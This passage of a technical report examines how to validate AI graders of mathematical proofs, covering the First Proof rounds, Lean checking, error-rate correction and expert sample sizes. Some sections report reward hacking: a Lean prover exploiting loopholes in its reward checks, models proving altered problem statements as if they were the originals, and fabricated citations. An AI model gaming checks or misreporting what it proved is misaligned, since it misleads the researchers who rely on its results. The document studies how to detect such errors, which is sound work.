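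Many of the failed solutions would be hard for an automated grader to catch from the text alone. On Problem 4, GPT-5.5 Pro deduced the result in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but the paper contains no such theorem. On Problem 5, it cited a real result but claimed that a property held everywhere, when the result gives it only almost everywhere. The editors noted that a non-expert would struggle to find this error. On Problem 8, ProofCouncil relied on a "fact" that its sources do not contain. After spending a long time on it, the referees concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

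A grader of research proofs therefore needs access to the literature and must check that each cited theorem establishes what the proof uses it for. A reference solution would help less than it does with olympiad problems, because several of the correct solutions took a different route from the human one. These included a proof of Problem 5 that impressed the referees and established a stronger intermediate result.

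Thirty experts spent two days grading, which comes to about one and a half expert-days per solution. By comparison, the *QEDBENCH* experts spent about 44 minutes per proof.

### The October round

The third round tested five systems on ten more problems, and about 30 referees met at Carnegie Mellon University in October to grade the results. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes the grading as double-blind, with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. Separate scores make it easier to see whether a weak result reflects faulty mathematics or poor exposition or attribution.

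The results, which First Proof (2026) announced on October 14, were much better than in June:

| System | Correct in June | Correct in October | Cost in June | Cost in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 or 7 | 9 | about $3,200 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 | 7 | $117 | $36 |

OpenAI's model was GPT-5.5 Pro in June and GPT-6 Astra in October. Each of the ten October problems was solved correctly by at least one system. But a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 made major errors in every solution it submitted, at a cost of about $2,000. Citations also remained a weakness. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions were judged to have adequate citations.

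The October round penalised wrong answers, so a system would do better to leave a problem blank than to submit a bad proof. Anthropic's system, Siege, left some problems blank. The benchmark therefore partly tests grading without a reference solution, since a system has to decide whether its own proof is good enough to submit.

First Proof has also published the human solutions, the AI solutions and the referees' reports from both rounds. Researchers could use them to test automated graders on research mathematics. They could have a model grade each solution with and without the human proof, then compare its verdicts with the referees'. They would have to keep the model from looking up the published reports. If the model, without the human proof, passed few of the solutions the referees rejected, there would be much less reason to worry about grading without a reference.

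### Letting a computer check the proof

A proof written in the formal language Lean doesn't need the usual kind of grader, because Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. A fluent argument with a gap will not pass, so the leniency rate is essentially zero as long as the formal statement correctly expresses the intended theorem.

Researchers already use this standard for open problems. In Tsoukalas and colleagues' *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), an AI agent that writes Lean proofs resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of Erdős's harder or more interesting problems and gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved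 none. Neither project needed referees to read the proofs line by line.

Lean's weakness as a grader is its low sensitivity. A correct proof in ordinary language fails unless someone, or some model, can translate it, and a failed translation doesn't show that the argument is wrong. In early October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Readers have to check the other 216 or so in the usual way. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

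Lean also can't check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, for example, says that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, 4/n is the sum of three fractions of the form 1/x, with x a positive whole number. If someone forgets to exclude n = 1, the statement becomes false, because three such fractions add up to at most 3. Lean would accept a short disproof, but the conjecture would still be open. Real mistakes can be much harder to see, since they may be in a definition several layers down. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after OpenAI's release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

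An expert therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions, but this usually takes far less time than reading the proof. This works very well for a yes-or-no question with a settled definition, but some questions don't have that form. Problem 9 in the June round of First Proof asked for a combinatorial interpretation of certain numbers, meaning a description of natural objects that the numbers count. Three systems gave different correct answers, and the referees found some of them more natural than others. Lean could verify that each formula gives the right numbers, but not that it answers the question satisfactorily.

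A formal check also doesn't test whether a proof credits its sources. Three of the systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had also set the problem. Some copied his terminology and even his labels without crediting him. All three solutions were mathematically sound and could in principle have passed in Lean. The referees passed them too, but noted that a journal would probably have rejected one of them immediately for the missing attribution.

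## Whether a grader's measured accuracy carries over to new models and subjects

The Rogan-Gladen correction lets researchers measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them for newer models or other fields, if the rates stay the same.

### The condition for reusing error rates

According to Lee and colleagues, the rates stay the same if the grader's chance of passing a solution depends only on whether the solution is correct. They consider this condition reasonable because researchers normally use the same grader and prompt on the calibration set and the new solutions.

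The same grader with the same prompt can have different error rates on different sets of proofs, because specificity is an average over the wrong proofs in each set. Suppose a grader rejects 90% of proofs with an obvious error and 30% of proofs with a well-hidden one. If 80% of a weak model's wrong proofs have obvious errors, the grader's specificity on them is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.78. If a stronger model's wrong proofs have the opposite mix, the specificity is 0.42.

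Correcting short and long responses separately, as Lee and colleagues suggest, would not solve this problem. The proofs would need to be sorted by how well their errors are hidden, which someone can do only after finding the errors.

### How a shift in the error rates distorts the corrected score

Fiedler derives a formula for the damage. If the grader's sensitivity on the new model differs from the measured value by Δq1 and its specificity by Δq0, the corrected pass rate is off by

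(θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0)/J

where θ is the new model's true pass rate and J is Youden's J on the original calibration set.

Take DeepSeek-V3's rates on *QEDBENCH*, a sensitivity of 0.877 and a specificity of 0.604, and a new model that gets 67.7% of its proofs right. Suppose the grader's specificity on this model is 0.10 lower, at 0.504. The grader then passes

0.677 × 0.877 + 0.323 × 0.496 = 0.754

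of the proofs, and the correction with the old rates gives

(0.754 + 0.604 − 1)/0.481 = 0.744

The corrected figure of about 74% is almost seven points too high, and only one point closer to the true rate than the raw pass rate is. Collecting more expert scores for the old model would not reduce this error.

The table shows how the error depends on the new model's true pass rate.

| True pass rate | Error if specificity is 0.10 lower | Error if sensitivity is 0.10 lower |
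|---|---|---|
| 20% | +16.6 points | −4.2 points |
| 67.7% | +6.7 points | −14.1 points |
| 90% | +2.1 points | −18.7 points |

A change in leniency therefore matters most for weak solvers. For a strong solver, the bigger risk is that the grader fails more valid proofs than expected, for example because they use unfamiliar approaches. The effects on a solver's score partly cancel if both error rates fall, but add up if one rises and the other falls.

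### Two solvers and four subjects

Fiedler tested whether error rates stay the same, using multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B acted as judges. The judges received each question and the solver's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler checked their decisions against the answer key.

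| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was a better solver than Qwen 2.5 by 4.8 percentage points. Fiedler corrected both solvers' marks using error rates measured only on Qwen 2.5, as a team might do when assessing a new model with labels only for an old one. The corrected marks put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points with Mistral Large as the judge and by 22 with Gemma 4 31B. The raw marks also put Gemma 3 behind, but by only about 12 points.

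Most of the difference in biology came from sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 4 31B passed 97.5% and 74.6%, respectively. The identical figures for Gemma 3 may be a coincidence, or both judges may have failed the same answers, perhaps because Gemma 3 had written too little reasoning to judge. If so, the set-up made the problem look worse than it would be for proofs, where the written argument is the whole answer.

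The mathematics results are less dramatic but more worrying, because a researcher would have seen little sign of the problem in the diagnostics. The two solvers were practically tied, at 73.8% and 73.5%. Applying the same error rates to both solvers gave Qwen 2.5 a false lead of 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and neither 95% confidence interval included a tie. PPI++, which used separate labels for each solver, put the gap at less than one point.

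Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the solvers before sharing error rates, but warns that passing this check is not enough. His engineering results show one way the check can miss a problem. Mistral Large's specificity was 0.16 lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen 2.5, while its sensitivity was about 0.06 higher. These shifts partly cancelled in J, and the confidence interval for the difference in J included zero. But opposite shifts add up in the corrected score, which put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points when its true lead was 1.2. Comparing the two rates separately would have revealed the problem, because the confidence interval for the difference in specificity was far from zero.

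Changing the subject can affect a grader's accuracy even more than changing the solver. The next table shows how Gemma 4 31B judged the answers of a single solver, Qwen 2.5.

| Subject | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Biology | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Law | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Engineering | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.43 |

The judge was lenient in biology and very harsh in engineering. If half of the engineering answers were correct, it would pass only about 30% of all the answers, and correcting that figure with the judge's rates from mathematics would lower the estimate to about 8%, even further from the true 50%. *QEDBENCH* found that its graders' bias also varied between fields within mathematics, although those fields are more alike than biology and engineering.

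These figures do not apply directly to proofs. A multiple-choice test counts a lucky guess as correct, so a judge that rightly objects to the reasoning behind it is marked wrong. The solvers were also small models. Still, the results show that error rates can depend on which solver wrote the answer, and two studies of olympiad problems suggest the same.

### Which model wrote the proof

Ma and colleagues broke down three graders' errors by which model wrote the proof. Each grader had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and all scores are out of 7.

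| Grader | Error on o3's proofs | Error on Gemini's proofs | Error on R1's proofs | Bias on o3's proofs | Bias on Gemini's proofs | Bias on R1's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.99 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.23 | 1.62 | 1.18 | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.18 | 1.43 | 1.50 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

Each grader had its largest mean absolute error on its own family's proofs. Gemini and R1 overrated their own proofs, but o3 underrated its own.

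These results don't clearly show that Gemini and R1 favour their own proofs. R1 was almost as generous to Gemini's proofs as to its own, and all three graders marked Gemini's proofs more generously than o3's, by 0.68 points when o3 graded, 1.51 when Gemini did and 0.73 when R1 did. Gemini's proofs seem to get generous marks from any grader, and the gap was roughly 0.8 points larger when Gemini was the grader. The gap may be partly because o3 was the strongest solver of the three and graders tend to overrate weak proofs more than good ones. When *QEDBENCH* controlled for the experts' scores, the largest bonus for proofs from a grader's own model family was about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

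The choice of calibration proofs can determine whether a grader appears biased. Someone who checked Gemini only on o3's proofs would find a bias of −0.09 and conclude that it needed no correction. Gemini would then overscore its own proofs by 1.42 points, or 20% of the maximum score.

*MathNet* shows similar differences among newer solvers. Its four graders were Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, all given the reference solution. The solvers attempted the same 35 problems under three conditions: with no help, with a related problem and its solution retrieved by software, and with a related problem and its solution chosen by experts. The table shows the average of the four graders' scores minus the experts' score, in percentage points.

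| Solver | No help | Related problem from software | Related problem from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.8 | −5.2 | +4.0 |
| GPT-5 | +10.3 | +6.6 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −16.0 | −22.4 | −11.1 |

In the no-help condition, the experts scored Gemini 3 Pro 12 points higher than GPT-5, but all four graders scored GPT-5 higher. If a grader had the same error rates on both solvers and was better than guessing, only chance could reverse their order. Chance could plausibly explain the reversal with 35 problems, since most of these scores have standard errors of 5 to 8 points. But the graders underrated Gemini 3 Pro by more than ten points in all three conditions. This makes chance a less convincing explanation, although the conditions all used the same problems.

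*MathNet* concludes that the graders broadly track the experts' ranking. The graders agree with the experts on large gaps, such as the one between GPT-5 and the small model Phi-4-reasoning-plus, but not on the order near the top. The comparison did not include GPT-5 as a grader, although GPT-5 graded the benchmark's main results on 6,400 problems, including its own solutions.

### Judges trained on older models

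Some graders are models trained specifically for grading, often on answers from the solvers available at the time. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such judges assess answers from newer solvers. The study used olympiad-style problems with known answers and divided the solvers into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. A judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer from the same solver and had to pick the correct one.

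The researchers trained three base models in three ways each. Every judge trained on the weak group's answers did worse on the strong group's, while the judges trained on the strong group's answers did better on those than on the weak group's. The mismatch between training and use therefore seems to matter more than any difficulty in spotting strong solvers' mistakes.

Retraining on the strong group's answers consistently helped. The retrained judges also graded the older answers about as well as judges trained on them, and sometimes better. A team that can label only one set of solutions should therefore probably label those of the newest models. All the judges lost some accuracy on questions that were not in their training data, even when the answers came from familiar solvers.

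These judges picked between two answers, which is easier than grading one proof. A general-purpose model with a grading prompt also has no special training on one group of solvers, so its accuracy may carry over better to new ones. But Fiedler's judges were prompted general-purpose models, and their error rates still varied from solver to solver.

### When the grader chooses or trains the solver

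The solvers discussed so far had no connection to the grader. When researchers use a grader to choose between models, they tend to pick one that the grader overrates. Suppose a team has ten equally good versions of a model, and the grader's error in each version's average score has a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the top-scoring version will look about 7.7 points better than it is. Error rates measured on the other nine versions would not reveal this overestimate.

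Training against a grader is a stronger form of the same selection. The model writes several proofs of a problem, the grader scores them, and training makes proofs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model's wrong proofs can then shift towards the kinds the grader misses, so specificity falls even though the grader is unchanged. In the example with obvious and hidden errors, such a shift lowered specificity from 0.78 to 0.42.

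*QED* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents that write and check proofs, describes an error that a grader might miss. Models sometimes changed the problem slightly, for instance by strengthening an assumption or proving only a special case, and presented a proof of the altered statement as a proof of the original. If that proof was valid, a grader that checked only the steps would pass it. A single agent that had to check the statement, the citations and every step at once also tended to overlook serious problems.

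*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much of the improvement from such training was real, though in medicine and science. A grader decided which criteria on a list each answer met, and a separate reference panel checked its decisions. Before training, the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of decisions, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%. Even with the stronger grader, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of the newly credited criteria in medicine and 19% to 28% in science.

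Most of the improvement under the stronger grader was therefore genuine, but roughly a fifth was not. Reassuringly, these rejection rates showed no upward trend during training. They are not directly comparable with the 8% disagreement before training, because that figure covers all decisions, not just new credits. Still, a grader with 92% agreement on ordinary answers can make errors on a much larger share of the gains that researchers most want to measure.

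Mathematics has a clear example of a model exploiting its checker, though the checker was conventional software, not an AI judge. During the training of *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a model that writes proofs in Lean, the pass rate jumped around step 80 because the model had found loopholes in the checks that decided which proofs earned a reward. Lean's kernel is very reliable, but the program that calls it and interprets the result may not be. The developers wrote a stricter check that analyses each proof's structure for signs of cheating, then resumed training from step 80. The retrained model produced a higher share of valid proofs.

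### A verifier that trains along with the solver

One response is to keep retraining the grader as the model it grades improves. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this with a grader called a verifier. Experts scored an initial set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained the verifier to predict those scores without a reference solution. The team then used the verifier's scores as the reward for training a proof-writing model. As that model improved, it produced proofs whose flaws the verifier could miss in a single attempt, so the team labelled such proofs and used them to retrain the verifier.

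In the last two rounds, the labelling was fully automatic:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, further runs check whether the fault is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof counts as correct. The pipeline discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

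Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments. The method takes advantage of the fact that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. The fourth step is its weak point. If the verifier misses a certain kind of error in every run, proofs containing that error enter the training data labeled as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept errors of that kind.

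The final results are nevertheless encouraging. Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs for 24 problems from three competitions and found 20 fully solved, including five of the six from the 2025 IMO. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks, and for the other problems, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. Training against the verifier evidently had not filled the model's best work with convincing but wrong proofs. But passing 64 checks is a far stricter test than a single score, so these results are little help in estimating how often one run of the verifier passes a wrong proof.

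The paper's comparison on the team's own 91 problems is much weaker evidence than its comparison on Luong and colleagues' 60 proof problems, where experts graded the proofs. On the 91 problems, the team's model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every field, but the final verifier did the grading, and only the team's model had been trained to satisfy versions of that verifier.

### When to validate again

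How much work a new validation takes depends on what has changed.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| A new grader or prompt | Run it on the proofs that experts have already scored |
| A new solver | Have experts score a random sample of its proofs |
| A new field or type of problem | Have experts score a sample from that field |
| A solver chosen or trained with the grader's marks | Have experts score new proofs by the final version |

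The first case needs no new expert scores. The second loses most of the work saved by sharing error rates, which was the reason for sharing them. Fiedler accepts this drawback, but adds that once a grader has proved stable across a particular set of models, researchers can share its error rates in later evaluations of those models.

Finding no significant difference between two solvers does not show that a grader's accuracy is stable. In Fiedler's mathematics test, the interval for the difference in Mistral Large's J ran from −0.25 to +0.02, which includes zero but also differences large enough to ruin a comparison. A better approach is to decide how large an error is acceptable and use the bias formula to find how far sensitivity or specificity can shift without exceeding it. With DeepSeek-V3's rates and a true pass rate of 67.7%, keeping the error below three percentage points requires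 specificity to stay within about 0.045 of its old value, or sensitivity within about 0.02, if only one of them changes.

A grader used for training should be validated on the kind of problems it will score, because a choice that improves accuracy on one set of proofs may not help on another. *QED-Nano* drew 60 problems at random from its training set to validate its grader. It compared each proof's score with the average for other attempts at the same problem, because adding a point to every attempt's score has no effect on this kind of training. Giving the grader a reference solution made it slightly less accurate on these problems, so *QED-Nano* left the solution out.

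Checking the grader once before training is not enough, because the proofs change as the model learns. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a simple digit task with known answers to track the verifier's reward and actual correctness separately, and feeds occasional audits back into the training. In proof training, experts would have to supply the audits. They should focus on proofs that the grader has passed, especially after a sudden rise in the pass rate, because any new way the model has learned to fool the grader would show up there.

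## How many expert scores a validation needs

Every new validation takes expert time, about 44 minutes per proof at the pace of the *QEDBENCH* experts. The number of proofs they must score depends on the precision required, the accuracy of the grader and the method used to combine their scores with the grader's. In the example below, the same 200 expert scores can be used to estimate a model's pass rate to within about 6 points with one method, but only to within 11 with another.

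### The variance of a corrected pass rate

Lee and colleagues give the variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate as

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J²

Here θ is the true pass rate, p is the raw pass rate, and n is the number of proofs that only the grader scored. The calibration set contains m0 flawed proofs and m1 sound ones. A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus about 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

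The first term accounts for random variation in the grader's marks on the new proofs, and the other two account for uncertainty about its error rates. Those two terms have different weights because specificity matters only for flawed proofs and sensitivity only for sound ones.

More grading by the model shrinks only the term with n, because only expert scores increase m0 and m1. Running the grader again on the same proofs can make its marks more consistent, but it can't show how often those marks are wrong.

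The formula contains J² because the correction divides by J, which magnifies every error. Halving J therefore doubles the width of the interval, and restoring the original width takes four times as many expert scores.

These intervals are approximate, and they are least accurate with small samples and rates near 0 or 1. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that finds 88% of 30 positive cases. The textbook interval runs from 76% to nearly 100%, while the more reliable Wilson interval runs from 72% to 96%. Lee and colleagues guard against the same problem by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each error-rate estimate.

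### What 200 expert scores buy

Suppose experts score a random 200 of a model's proofs and an automated grader scores a very large number of others. The true pass rate is 67.7%, and the grader has DeepSeek-V3's error rates from *QEDBENCH*, with q1 = 0.877 and q0 = 0.604. The Rogan-Gladen interval then works out as follows:

1. On average, the 200 proofs include 135.4 sound ones and 64.6 flawed ones.
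2. The specificity term is 0.323² × 0.604 × 0.396 / 64.6 = 0.000386.
3. The sensitivity term is 0.677² × 0.877 × 0.123 / 135.4 = 0.000365.
4. Their sum, divided by 0.481², is 0.00325.
5. The square root is 0.057, and 1.96 times that is 0.112, so the interval is about ±11 points.

With 1,000 proofs scored by the grader alone, the interval would be ±12.6 points. An unlimited number of such proofs would reduce that margin by less than 1.5 points.

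The experts' scores alone do much better. Their average has a variance of 0.677 × 0.323 / 200 = 0.00109, which gives ±6.5 points.

PPI++ multiplies that variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ² is the squared correlation between the grader's marks and the experts'. For pass-or-fail marks,

ρ² = J²·θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p)) = 0.231 × 0.219 / 0.201 ≈ 0.25

The variance falls to 0.00082 and the interval to about ±5.6 points. Without the grader, the same precision would require 200/(1 − 0.25), or about 267 expert scores, so using the grader is equivalent to adding about 67 expert scores.

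The Rogan-Gladen method does so badly because it uses the experts' scores only to estimate the grader's error rates, and not as direct evidence of how many proofs are sound. With unlimited automated grading, m expert scores under PPI++ give the same precision as m/(1 − ρ²) expert scores used alone. Under Rogan-Gladen, the equivalent number is smaller by m.

| Grader | ρ² | Worth of 200 scores with PPI++ | Worth with Rogan-Gladen |
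|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.13 | 229 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 267 | 67 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.32 | 296 | 96 |
| AnswerAutoGrader (short answers) | 0.95 | about 4,100 | about 3,900 |

Using a grader with Rogan-Gladen therefore wastes labels whenever ρ² is below one half. Reusing the error rates across models could make up for this. With DeepSeek-V3, a calibration set of about 600 proofs gives the same precision as 200 fresh expert scores, so reusing it would save labels from the fourth model of similar strength onward. Reuse isn't worth the risk unless someone has shown that the error rates hold across those models.

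### Why more grading stops helping

In practice, the number of proofs is limited. Arawjo recommends estimating the gain in advance with

effective sample size = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

where N is the total number of proofs, including the m that experts score. With DeepSeek-V3's error rates and 1,000 proofs in all, 200 expert scores are worth about 250.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works in the other direction, from the desired precision to the number of expert scores. If experts alone would need n* scores, then with a grader they need

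m = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

As the total number of proofs, N, grows, the number that experts must score, m, approaches n*(1 − ρ²) but never goes below it. For a target equivalent to 200 expert scores, a very good grader with a ρ² of 0.7 would leave experts about 92 of 400 proofs to score, or 65 of 2,000, and at least 60 however many proofs there are. With DeepSeek-V3 as the grader, they would always need to score at least about 150.

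Both formulas need a value of ρ² before the main study begins, and a small pilot gives only a very rough estimate. If 30 expert scores show a correlation of 0.5, the usual approximate interval for the true correlation runs from 0.17 to 0.73, so ρ² could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.53. A cautious plan uses a value from the lower part of that range. Arawjo advises at least 30 expert scores for each model or condition, and the accompanying software does not apply PPI with fewer than 15.

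Labels used for tuning the grader don't count towards these totals. Arawjo asks for a separate set of proofs for tuning, and considers it cheating to change the prompt, even informally, after looking at where the grader disagreed with the experts.

Adding graders also leaves fewer expert scores for each combination of verdicts. Five pass-or-fail graders can produce 32 combinations, so 200 expert scores leave an average of about six for each. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), simple ways of combining the verdicts often captured most of the useful signal on real benchmarks. With a few hundred expert scores, learning a separate correction for every combination is rarely worthwhile.

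### A figure of 200 that does not generalise

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 calibration proofs produce an interval shorter than 0.1, or 10 percentage points. It would be easy to take this as a general guide, but the example is unusual. The raw pass rate is 30%, the sensitivity is 0.9 and the specificity is 0.7, so the corrected estimate is

(0.3 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0

The method cuts off the part of the interval below zero, which is more than half of it. Even with this cut, 200 proofs split evenly between sound and flawed give an interval from 0 to about 0.13 under the published formula. An interval narrower than 0.1 takes about 360 proofs, so the paper's figure may be the number of each kind of proof, not the total.

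With the same grader and a raw pass rate of 50%, the corrected estimate is 33% and the interval has room on both sides. An even split of m proofs gives a variance of

[ (0.667² × 0.21 + 0.333² × 0.09) / (m/2) ] / 0.6² ≈ 0.574/m

An interval has a total length of 0.1 when 1.96·√(0.574/m) equals 0.05, which gives an m of about 880. That is more than four times the quoted number. At 44 minutes per proof, it would take about 650 hours of expert time.

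### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that under certain conditions a grader can at most double the value of the expert scores, however many proofs it grades. The conditions are:

- Experts and grader both give pass-or-fail marks.
- Experts score a random sample of the model's outputs.
- The method gives an unbiased estimate of the pass rate.
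- The grader agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs are correct.

Dorner and colleagues describe the last condition as a grader being no better than the model it judges. This reading fits question answering, where a judge has to know the answer. For proofs, a more literal reading is useful. A grader that passes every proof agrees with the experts at a rate equal to the share of proofs that are sound, so the condition covers any grader that agrees with them no more often than this one does.

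Suppose 90 of 100 proofs are sound and the grader makes ten mistakes, as many as there are flawed proofs. ρ² is highest if the grader fails all ten flawed proofs and also ten sound ones. Half of its fails are then wrong, ρ² is 0.44, and each expert score is worth 1.8. As the share of sound proofs approaches 100%, ρ² in this best case approaches 0.5 and the multiplier approaches its limit of 2.

Under these conditions, the theorem and the algebra for Rogan-Gladen together imply that a Rogan-Gladen estimate calibrated on the model's own proofs cannot be more precise than the average of the experts' scores.

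The limit is most restrictive for strong solvers. A grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 would be much better than those in *QEDBENCH*. If 40% of a model's proofs are sound, ρ² for this grader is 0.63 and each expert score is worth 2.7. If 95% are sound, ρ² falls to 0.25 and each expert score is worth 1.3, because most of the grader's fails are then mistakes.

The limit can be higher when judging is much easier than solving, as with short answers and a key. A reference solution similarly makes proofs easier to grade. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general version in which the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the evaluated model, and the limit becomes 2/ε. A grader that makes half as many mistakes could thus at most quadruple the value of the labels. Using a judge's confidence instead of a right-or-wrong verdict can also help. When the researchers used the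 probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to an answer, every expert label became more valuable, though the gain stayed below a factor of two for a stronger model.

In their tests on multiple-choice questions and chat answers, gains exceeded two only when strong models judged much weaker ones, apart from a slight excess with the confidence scores. The judges in those tests are now old, but the theorem does not depend on them. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the *QEDBENCH* experts more often than the proofs were sound, so the theorem does not limit their gains. Even so, their gains are only 1.3 and 1.5, well short of doubling the labels.

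### Several proofs of one problem

These counts assume the proofs are independent, but most collections contain several proofs of each problem, and a grader that misunderstands a problem may misgrade every proof of it.

Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect. If the errors on two proofs of the same problem have a correlation of k, and there are B proofs per problem, then

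design effect = 1 + k(B − 1)

and the effective number of proofs is the actual number divided by this. The table applies the formula to four collections with assumed values of k.

| Collection | Proofs | Problems | Worth if k = 0.1 | Worth if k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 435 | 145 | 363 | 272 |
| *QEDBENCH* | about 1,360 | 272 | 971 | 618 |
| Ospanov and colleagues | 48 | 6 | 28 | 15 |
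| IMO-GradingBench | 1,000 | 30 | 236 | 93 |

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* compared graders on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench and then ran its cheap graders on all 1,000. The full set has five times as many proofs but covers the same 30 problems, so if k is 0.3, the effective number of scores rises only from 74 to 93.

A small number of problems also makes the uncertainty hard to estimate. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters, which here means problems. With fewer, the usual formulas tend to give intervals that are too narrow. According to the same paper, comparisons among 11 to 20 models, each treated as a cluster, can produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

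*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation between proofs of the same problem from the data. The effective sample size then ranges from the number of problems, if those proofs are perfectly correlated, to the number of proofs, if they are uncorrelated. Anglin found that small nested samples also need wider intervals, based on the number of groups rather than the number of texts.

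For a fixed number of expert scores, it is better to cover more problems than to score more attempts at each. But when two models are compared on the same problems, the difficulty of each problem affects both and largely cancels in the difference between their scores. For such a comparison, experts should score both models' proofs of the same randomly chosen problems, and the analysis should pair the scores by problem.

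### Dividing the scores between sound and flawed proofs

The Rogan-Gladen variance depends on m0 and m1 separately, so the mix of proofs affects the precision. Minimising the variance for a fixed total gives

m0/m1 = (1 − θ)·√(q0(1 − q0)) / ( θ·√(q1(1 − q1)) )

Experts should score more flawed proofs when the model's true pass rate is low or its flawed proofs are hard to grade. In the example that needed 880 scores, the best mix is about three quarters flawed proofs, which reduces the total to about 700.

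Lee and colleagues use a simpler approximation:

m0/m1 ≈ (1/p − 1)·√( (1 − q0)/(1 − q1) )

Assuming error rates close to zero gives a mix of 63% flawed proofs in this example. That mix needs about 745 scores and captures most of the saving. The procedure starts with ten proofs of each kind, estimates the error rates, and then uses them to set the mix for the remaining proofs.

The saving is not always worth pursuing. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, raising the flawed share from the 32% in a random sample to the best mix of 42% would shrink the interval only from ±11.2 to ±11.0 points.

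Researchers also can't tell which proofs are flawed until an expert has read them. If they instead choose 100 proofs that the grader passed and 100 that it failed, the measured sensitivity can be skewed. With DeepSeek-V3's rates, about 82 of the passed proofs and 30 of the failed ones would be sound, so the sensitivity would appear to be 82/112, or 73%, when it is really 87.7%. To correct this, researchers must weight the two groups by their shares of all graded proofs. Published collections avoid the problem because experts have already identified the flawed proofs.

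For PPI++, Kim instead suggests collecting more expert scores on the kinds of items where the grader predicts experts badly. In one example, half of 1,000 items have a ρ² of 0.8 and the other half 0.3. Matching the precision of 200 expert scores then takes 33 scores from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in all, while a uniform sample would take about 101. Kim's largest saving was 12.9%, with a much bigger gap between the groups. For mathematics, dividing the sample by field is therefore more useful for finding fields where the grader fails than for reducing the number of expert scores.

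### Choosing which proofs to label

Random samples can be unlucky, especially small ones. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other language models to avoid the worst samples. Their aim is to estimate how well a judge agrees with humans, by a measure such as a rank correlation. The method works like this:

1. The judge and several other models score every item.
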